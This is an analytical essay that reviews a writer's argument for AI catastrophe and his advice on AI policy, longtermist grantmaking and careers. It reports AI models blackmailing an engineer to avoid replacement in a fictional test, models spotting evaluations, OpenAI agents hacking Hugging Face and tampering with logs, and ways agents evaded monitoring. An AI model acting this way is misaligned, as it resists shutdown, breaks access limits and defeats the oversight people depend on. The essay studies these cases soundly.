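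Zhang thinks many readers accept that AI will become very intelligent but still picture a chatbot, or an encyclopedia with superhuman knowledge. He gives three reasons to expect AI that pursues goals. Companies already sell agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which carries out programming projects by itself, and are building robots that AI can control. AI systems are also making longer plans, although in February 2026 they still had trouble keeping a plan coherent for several days. Most importantly, goal-seeking systems are worth more. An AI that runs a factory, hires the workers and handles the logistics is more useful than one that only advises the owner. An army will often prefer a drone that plans its own attack to one that must wait for a slow human to direct each action.

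Zhang claims only that many systems will seek goals, which is more modest than the usual version of the argument. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes the standard first step as the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. That claim rests partly on a theoretical argument that systems with some goals will become more strongly goal-directed over time. Commercial and military incentives are enough to make Zhang's claim very plausible.

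But those incentives favour agents that pursue their owner's goals, such as a factory owner's, until the job is done. Nobody wants to buy an agent with lasting aims of its own, the kind that could cause the catastrophe in step four. Zhang needs step three to explain how companies trying to build the first kind could end up with the second.

One reader of the draft thought the second step contradicted the later ones. The reader argued that the pressure to deploy an AI disappears quickly if companies can't control it, whether it is unreliable in ordinary ways or attempts a takeover. The reader concluded that if people control AI well enough to use it widely, they have probably also aligned it well enough to prevent extinction.

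This is a good objection where failures are frequent and visible, since an owner whose AI keeps ordering the wrong steel will stop using it. But a good record over 10,000 ordinary tasks is very little evidence of how an AI will behave in a situation that comes up once in ten million, such as a chance to escape human control without being caught. Zhang's argument depends on AI systems behaving differently in those rare situations and on companies being unable to find this out in advance. The objection also assumes that the danger starts with widespread use, but companies use their own unreleased models internally, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

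### Whether training can fix the goals

Programmers tell traditional software exactly what to do under each condition. Modern AI developers instead begin by training a network on text that Zhang estimates would fill several thousand libraries, until it becomes extremely good at predicting the next word. The resulting base model might answer a request for tax help with an insult, because people on the internet often do. Developers then have the model play an AI assistant in many scenarios and condition it to respond in the ways they want.

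Zhang thinks this works up to a point. It gets rid of open disobedience and public embarrassments, because companies notice them. He expects it to work less well as AI becomes more capable, since AI systems will recognise when people are testing them and hide signs of other goals. He also expects them to develop stronger tendencies to preserve themselves and their goals, and to face situations very unlike their training.

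His main evidence was that "almost all frontier models", the most advanced ones, would in many situations try to blackmail developers to avoid being shut down. This goes back to a test that Anthropic described in May 2025. According to the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The prompt also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When its only options were blackmail and accepting replacement, it often threatened to reveal the affair. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with decision-makers by email. An Anthropic researcher added that blackmail occurred across all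 frontier models. Zhang's essay says in one place that it happens "in some lab conditions", which is closer to the evidence than "many situations".

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised this kind of research without dismissing the danger. It compared the research to experiments in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on AI scheming also relied too much on anecdotes and too little on proper control conditions. In the blackmail test, for example, researchers would want to know how much of the behaviour came from how they had set up the story.

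In later research at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model had treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had probably picked up these expectations from science fiction. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats and had not prepared it to act with tools. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These findings give less support to Zhang's idea of a growing instinct for self-preservation, but they do support his claim that the blackmail was a side effect of training. A threat can still do harm when the AI sending it is acting out a story.

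The claim about "almost all" frontier models was also out of date when he made it. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on the test. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026) tested 22 models from nine developers in scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely fixed the problem in their latest models.

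How Anthropic fixed it matters more for Zhang's argument than the score does. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in the blackmail test and two similar ones:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the tests | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
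| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test could produce a good score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had that sort of training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did. Zhang had this problem in mind when he called such fixes a bandaid. Training on chats about users' dilemmas is evidence against him, because the chats looked nothing like the test and still improved behaviour both there and in a broader assessment. His third step requires this kind of generalisation to fail as AI becomes more capable, which may happen but can't be shown by these experiments.

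Perfect scores are also hard to interpret if models can detect when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which models were very good at telling test conversations from real ones. Companies therefore can't use the scores to prove that their models are safe, but Zhang also can't treat bad scores as evidence for his view and ignore good ones. A fairer test would be to hide a goal in a model and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. If they could do this reliably with very capable models, the claim that nobody can verify an AI's goals would be much weaker.

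### Could happen, or likely to happen

Zhang describes two ways in which AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone. It might do so as a precaution, since humans could interfere with its plans or build a rival superintelligence. It might also kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Data centres might run better on a much colder Earth or one without an atmosphere, and several AIs might fight a war in which human deaths mattered as little to them as bats' deaths did to the armies in the first Gulf War. Any of this could happen if AI were very capable and had somewhat different goals from ours, even if it were not conscious, evil or hostile to people.

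Michael St Jules thought that a sceptic would need more than this. Commenting on the draft, he listed four points:

- Humans maintain the hardware that AI depends on, and can shut it down or destroy it.
- Trying to kill everyone would therefore be risky for the AI, which might fail or lose the people who keep it running.
- Developers may be able to make AI risk-averse even if they can't give it the right goals.
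- Humanity is resilient, and governments and armies would respond to a threat of this size.

The essay does not answer these points directly. Zhang told one critic of the draft that an objection seemed wrong to him and wasn't worth going into in an introductory post, but he did not say why. His second step partly answers the first two points, because an AI that controls factories and robots would eventually need people much less. But gaining that control takes time, which conflicts with his claim that the earliest superhuman AIs might attack to prevent rivals. An AI that attacked early would still depend on human workers, and waiting would give people time to build the rivals.

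The third point is the most interesting because it offers some safety even if alignment fails. Suppose an AI can get 25 units of whatever it wants by cooperating, 100 by taking over, and nothing if a takeover fails. If it maximises the expected amount, it should attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above 25%. If it is risk-averse and values each amount by its square root, cooperation is worth 5 and a successful takeover 10, so it should attempt one only when its chance is above 50%. Developers would still have to verify that they had made the AI risk-averse, which raises the problem in Zhang's third step again. An AI that was afraid of being shut down might also decide that cooperation was the riskier choice.

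These objections make a takeover less likely but not impossible, so it matters whether Zhang is arguing that one is likely or only that it is possible. In his fourth step, he claims only that things *can* end very badly. Elsewhere in the essay he goes further, writing that superhuman minds with different goals will reshape the world for their own purposes, and that by default people won't get what they want. When a LessWrong reader who was writing a refutation praised the moderate "can", Zhang replied that he had removed many of his usual expressions of uncertainty because he thought readers would enjoy the essay more.

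The four steps support the weaker claim well, but they don't show that catastrophe is likely. That would require a probability for each step and a final step claiming that things *will* go badly. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41%. At 95% each it would be 81%, and at 50% only about 6%. Zhang gives no such numbers. He also lists several ways catastrophe might be avoided, including safety methods that turn out to work, regulation, an international deal to slow or pause AI, and luck. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. This stronger conclusion requires it to defend the premises that people will build AI capable of this if they can, and that some of it will be misaligned. But a catastrophe this large doesn't have to be likely to justify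 a great deal of work on preventing it, so the weaker claim may be enough for that purpose.

Zhang also worries about outcomes other than extinction. In a 2026 comment on the EA Forum, he said he was more concerned about AI takeover and extreme concentration of power than about random destruction by terrorists, "human or otherwise". One of his reasons was another user's analysis, which he had not checked in detail. The essay suggests another reason. Terrorists who want to destroy humanity have to overcome the resilience St Jules described, and survivors can rebuild. An AI or a small group that wants lasting control has a reason to keep everyone else from recovering, and doesn't need to kill them all. When a reader suggested adding the danger of a few people controlling obedient AI to the essay, Zhang left it out because he thought most readers already distrusted technology executives with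 that much power, and he feared the topic would distract from his other points.

### What would change his mind

Zhang has also described on the EA Forum what he would do if AI hadn't caused a catastrophe some years from now. If AI had become much more capable and the world still looked fairly normal, he would think it most likely that governments had jointly slowed its development or learned to manage the risks. He would then decide whether to keep working on AI safety based on how good that governance was and whether it needed his help. He thought it possible but less likely that alignment would turn out to be easy, in which case he would ask the new AI systems what he should do.

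He found it more plausible that he would be wrong because AI stopped improving. It might master a few more fields, as it had mathematics and cybersecurity, but stall in robotics, persuasion and long-term autonomy, and be unable to automate its own development. In that case, he thought some people should still work on safety, perhaps on theory, but he would probably move to something else. If capabilities were extremely high and still rising, with alignment and governance unsolved, he would still treat catastrophe as close.

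Zhang said his case would probably be wrong for some important reason if AI spent three to five years being superhumanly good at science, long-term planning and robotics (or a substitute for robotics, such as persuasion) without a major catastrophe. The years only start to count once AI has all of these abilities, so slow progress in robotics could delay the test for a long time.

The limit also suggests that he believes more than his fourth step says. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory that gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in each year with such AI, and thinks there is almost no danger if the theory is false. After four safe years, they should still be about 72% confident. If the yearly chance were 40% instead, their confidence should fall to about 34%. Three to five safe years would therefore show that Zhang was probably wrong only if he expected catastrophe to be likely and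 to come soon after AI reached that level.

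## His advice on AI policy, funding and careers

If catastrophe could come soon after AI becomes superhuman, safeguards have to exist before then and cover the places where the most capable models first appear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Zhang published *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* (2026), an essay on what companies, governments and readers should do in response.

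### Rules for models inside AI companies

Zhang wrote that governments and companies had put most of their limited safety work into stopping customers from misusing AI products. A company can test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests and ban people who abuse it. But the July incident had no obviously malicious user, and one of the models was not yet on sale. The danger came from internal deployment, which is an AI company's own use of its models, including unreleased ones. Zhang expects the most powerful and least guarded models always to be the ones deployed internally. A rule that takes effect at public release doesn't cover the weeks or months when only the company is using the model.

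He thought that companies should probably have to meet four requirements at minimum:

- Independent or semi-independent outside auditors watch over all internal deployments.
- The company logs what untested and untrusted models do, so that it can catch an incident right after it happens.
- The company always reports incidents as serious as this one.
- The company is very open about what its internal models can do.

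After the incident, OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices, but only for six days. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, a reader criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and thought legislators should consider forcing companies to accept this after serious incidents. Zhang's auditors, by contrast, would be there before anything went wrong.

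The investigation did help answer one of Zhang's questions, whether the models recognised that their actions were illegal. The same discussion quotes an agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious, so at least one agent could tell that something was wrong.

Logging proved to be only a partial solution. In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI was already monitoring these agents. An AI model reviewed each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. Yet Zhang suspected that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI must have kept records of the agents' reasoning, since investigators could study it in August, but if Zhang is right, nobody had read the relevant records in time. Greenblatt (2026),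 summarising the investigation, added that agents had tried to tamper with logs, so a company also needs to store its records where the agents can't change them.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) described a separate case in which the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid the company's monitoring. It also reported that when the three-week test began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect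 frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is close to what Zhang wanted from logging, and it covers evaluations, where the July incident began. But OpenAI adopted the policy voluntarily and could drop it.

Incident reporting is the one requirement that American states have begun to write into law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027. The investigators examined events from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI published its account on 21 July. If the break-in met the legal definitions and the reporting period began on 13 July, California's deadline would have been 28 July and New York's 16 July. New York's rule would have been much stricter,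 but no deadline helps while the company is unaware of the incident, so Zhang was right to ask for monitoring as well as reporting. The nearest law on audits is in Illinois, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but this is far from continuous oversight.

Zhang gave no detail on how much companies should disclose about their internal models. A public list of capabilities would help governments prepare, but competitors would learn from it what is possible. Companies could give regulators the full list and the public a shorter one, though outsiders would then have to trust the regulators.

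He admitted that he had no great plan for reducing the risks of internal deployment. He called transparency far from sufficient, because auditors might discover that a model is trying to escape human control but not know how to fix the problem. He therefore urged politicians to take a public position on AI safety. He thought a bipartisan bill introduced at the time, on a "kill switch" for AI systems, was a good start, but that planning later legislation mattered more. He also told politicians that early support would help their careers as AI became the most important issue.

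One reader objected that Zhang was repeating press releases. The reader argued that the models had merely done what OpenAI programmed them to do, and that companies with closed models advertise the danger of their technology to gain influence over the rules for open ones. The worry about influence is reasonable for some AI regulation, since large companies can afford compliance costs that small developers can't. But it doesn't fit this case well, because Hugging Face, which distributes open models, announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and Zhang's four requirements apply to companies that keep powerful models to themselves.

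### Looking for projects and founders

Zhang's funding work began from the more optimistic view that longtermists had plenty of money but too few large projects to spend it on. In 2022 he led Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team, which mainly aimed to help create "megaprojects" that could each spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had a decent chance of reducing existential risk. In *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism Team Did in 2022*, Zhang (2022) reported that the team averaged about five full-time staff and spent about $721,000 in 11 months.

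The team collected a few hundred ideas and cut them to just over 100. Staff scored these on likely impact, tractability, risk of doing harm, cost and how well the team was suited to them. They then investigated some ideas in "speedruns" of about ten hours each. They finished 13 of a planned 20 and studied a few subjects in more depth, including using ultraviolet light to kill airborne germs indoors.

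Finding founders was harder. Zhang had been excited about shelters that could help humanity survive a catastrophe, but he found no team he considered an excellent fit to build them. He judged his own coordination of similar projects "mediocre-to-poor". The search went better for the early-warning forecasting centre. Alex D, who had read his proposal, had experience in epidemic intelligence and management, and by the end of the year the two were seeking money for a version called Farpoint. The team's other researchers started Condor Camp, which ran a workshop for 13 Brazilian students, and Pathfinder, which had advised or was advising 110 people on their careers.

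When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, EA lost one of its largest sources of money. Zhang estimated that the collapse and a fall in technology shares had cut EA's total funds to about a quarter of what they had been at the start of the year, so megaprojects made much less sense. He had recommended 16 grants for FTX's charitable fund, and he apologised for the trouble this had caused the recipients. Several of his colleagues moved into an Existential Security team, which according to Rethink Priorities (2023) spent the winter revising its strategy and then planned a programme for entrepreneurs.

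Zhang's review described what the team did without judging whether it had done well, partly because self-evaluations can easily be biased. He had explained why in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021). Motivated reasoning means looking harder for evidence that supports what one wants to be true. One of his examples was a consultant who had estimated the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company that made it. Ten years later, the consultant noticed that nearly every estimate slightly favoured the device, though each was reasonable by itself. Such errors compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so ten numbers that are each 10% too favourable give a result about 2.6 times the correct value.

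Zhang thought EA was prone to this because its projects rarely get quick feedback and the people who assess an organisation often work for it. He proposed that the community pay outsiders to evaluate its main organisations, but could not see how this would work for Open Philanthropy, because almost every possible evaluator depended on its money. His evidence that the problem was common was a handful of flawed analyses, and he later agreed that the theory was stronger than the examples. A year after publishing the post, he said he knew of no decision it had improved and that it had probably not been worth the time.

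### What an extra dollar buys

From January 2022, Zhang also worked part-time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly gave small grants to individuals and new projects. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of about $34,600. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and others sometimes added scores. The fund approved applications whose average score was above a threshold.

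In August 2023 the fund was short of money, and Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained what donations would pay for. They ranked six months of real applications by score, worked out how far different budgets would stretch, and wrote fictional examples based on applications at each level:

| Money for six months | Threshold | Example of a grant added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | $40,000 for a senior contractor to spend four months at a leading AI safety organisation |
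| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $10,000 for a workshop on project management |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers don't find very useful |

The fund had about $1 million and a threshold of 2.9. It could already afford the senior contractor, so a new donor would pay for grants like the translation. Suppose the first $1 million does 10 units of good per $1,000 and the next $4 million does 2. The whole $5 million averages 3.6 units per $1,000, but a donor who gives after the first million buys only 2. Charities usually advertise their average or best work, so donors who rely on this can greatly overestimate what their own money will do.

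Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to the fund for every $1 that others gave. If that $2 would otherwise have done no good, a donor should give elsewhere only when the alternative is more than three times as good per dollar. If it would have done just as much good elsewhere, the alternative only has to be better than the fund per dollar. Zhang and Parikh told donors not to give to the fund if they preferred another charity after accounting for the match.

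### Why a promising project may lack funding

In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Zhang argued that grantmakers should not study most borderline applications closely. An application is usually borderline because the project would do only a modest amount of good, much less than the best grants do, so the decision matters little either way. Closer study is worthwhile when a project might be either very good or very harmful and more research could reveal which. Otherwise, he thought, grantmakers do more good by finding excellent people and persuading them to start projects.

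A later guide that Zhang's post partly inspired, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, compares the value of finding an exceptional project with that of judging a borderline one correctly. Moving $1 million from a project at the funding threshold to one ten times as good creates $9 million of value, measured at the threshold. Correctly approving a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the threshold creates $500,000, so finding the exceptional project is worth 18 times as much. The comparison leaves out time. If finding an exceptional project takes more than 18 times as long as judging a borderline one, the manager would do more good by reviewing applications.

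Zhang also concluded, with regret, that detailed feedback for applicants was rarely worthwhile. Changing someone's plans well takes several conversations, and a hasty remark from a funder can have too much influence. Ariel Pontes, the founder of EA Romania, disagreed in *Grantmakers should give more feedback* (2024) and reported that many applicants shared his frustration. The Long-Term Future Fund left about 615 applications unfunded in the year described above, and an hour of feedback on each would have taken one person about 15 working weeks. That workload is a strong argument against detailed letters from part-time managers, but not against a sentence telling applicants whether the main problem was the project or its fit with them.

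Private reasons for rejection also cause problems for other funders. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Zhang warned new donors that a well-known project without funding may already have failed someone else's checks. For example, suppose 100 projects look promising, but 20 have serious hidden problems. A careful funder supports 60 of the 80 sound projects and 2 of the 20 bad ones. The remaining projects all still look promising to a new donor, but 20 are sound and 18 are bad, so the share with serious problems has risen from 20% to 47%.

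His anonymised cases show what an outsider could miss. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised as common. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant, or had been credibly accused of plagiarism or faking data. Some donors had funded projects that the Long-Term Future Fund had already turned down, because they were confident the fund would support them. The fund couldn't simply publish its reasons, because many were confidential and public rejections might cause other funders to copy its mistakes.

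More funders also give a harmful project more chances to be funded. If five funders examine it independently and each has a 10% chance of missing the problem, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. But Zhang also included a case where another funder supported an applicant he was still investigating and, as far as he could later tell, none of his worries came true.

A commenter involved with Manifund thought that longtermist funding might resemble early investment in companies, where one huge success makes up for many failures. If 95 of 100 projects achieve nothing, one does 1,000 units of good and four do 100 units of harm each, funding them all does 600 units of net good. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. Another commenter pointed out that investors can lose only their money,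 while a bad grant can damage other people's work. Nobody in the exchange knew which set of numbers was closer to the truth. In either case, a new donor loses little by asking applicants who else has considered them and then calling those funders. The Manifund commenter was now somewhat more inclined to do this.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

By August 2026, when the managers announced that they would close the fund, it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's leader gave his own reasons. Many other funders now supported AI safety, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. The grants that excited him most also tended to create legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. He thought the fund's reputation reflected the judgment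 of particular people, so he did not hand over its name. Giving What We Can took a similar view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and declined to apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one.

The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a joint funding round called Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff, which should help with the slow responses and lack of feedback that Zhang described. EA Funds expects a lot of money from people who became rich through AI, and wants to start organisations that can use it. Zhang's team made a similar bet in 2022 and lost most of the expected money within a year. This time the grants will usually be below $150,000, so they can be useful even if the larger sums never arrive.

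### Advice on careers

Zhang has long been wary of letting organisations make people's career decisions for them. In his 2020 AMA, he told people starting out as generalists to question received wisdom, and said that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in EA, was not the only source of truth about which jobs do good. Professional advisers usually know more about a field, but they know less about the person asking. He thought we were very far from a world where advisers were so much better than individuals that people should just obey them. In his 2021 essay, he added that the people who go to work at EA organisations are those who believe in them, so they also supply most of the arguments for working there. He agreed with those arguments, but thought people should allow for the bias.

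He doubted that many people set out to become generalists. More often they do what needs doing or what interests them, and specialise if one activity continues to seem worthwhile. Some settle at age 12 and others after 30 attempts. Specialising late or never has drawbacks, since someone who takes up programming as an adult may never catch up with someone who began as a child, and other people find specialists easier to place.

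His advice became more urgent in 2026, when he suggested that some readers of his essay on the July incident might change careers or start projects, and encouraged all of them to learn about AI risk and discuss it publicly. In an EA Forum comment, he offered to advise someone on writing about AI safety for people who work on climate change. He thought the ideal author would be a climate scientist or policymaker who had moved to AI safety, because climate experts would trust that person more than they would trust him, and he might miss nuances of their culture.

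He asked employees of AI companies to press for more safeguards and openness, and to decide in advance what would make them quit. He warned that without clear limits, people excuse each new failure and gradually come to see it as normal. A useful limit has to be as precise as a good forecasting question. "I will leave if the company deploys a model that failed its own safety tests" is much harder to explain away than "I will leave if the company becomes reckless", which can be reinterpreted endlessly. Writing the limit down and showing it to a friend would make it even harder to explain away.

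Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, went further in October with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Which advice an employee should follow depends mostly on whether people inside can still change what their company does. Someone with the authority to delay a dangerous deployment may do more good by staying, while someone whose objections never change anything is giving the company skill and credibility for little in return. Zhang told staff that their influence would not last long, because their employers were trying to replace them with AI. If he is right, his advice will become more like Bengio's over time. But if everyone who cares about safety left, the companies would lose the people most likely to notice an incident and insist on reporting it.

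In a comment on the EA Forum, Zhang criticised people who ask others to "sacrifice their souls" for a good cause by lying, covering up their own side's crimes or, as officials and journalists, breaking professional duties. He was sceptical of all such arguments, but said this was not because he valued moral purity above good results. As a grantmaker, he also considered results when deciding how to handle conflicts of interest. He first withdrew from decisions involving even minor connections, but found that the people with connections often knew the most about an application. He later kept strict rules for romantic partners and usually withdrew from decisions involving employers, housemates and close friends, but for most other relationships he only disclosed the connection.

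The motivated reasoning he described in 2021 is a good reason to share his scepticism. Someone convinced that AI threatens everyone will find it easy to believe that a particular lie is necessary, and each exposed lie makes later true warnings less credible. Employees who discover a hidden danger also have honest options, such as objecting internally, resigning and explaining why, or in some cases reporting it under the whistleblower protections in California's AI law.
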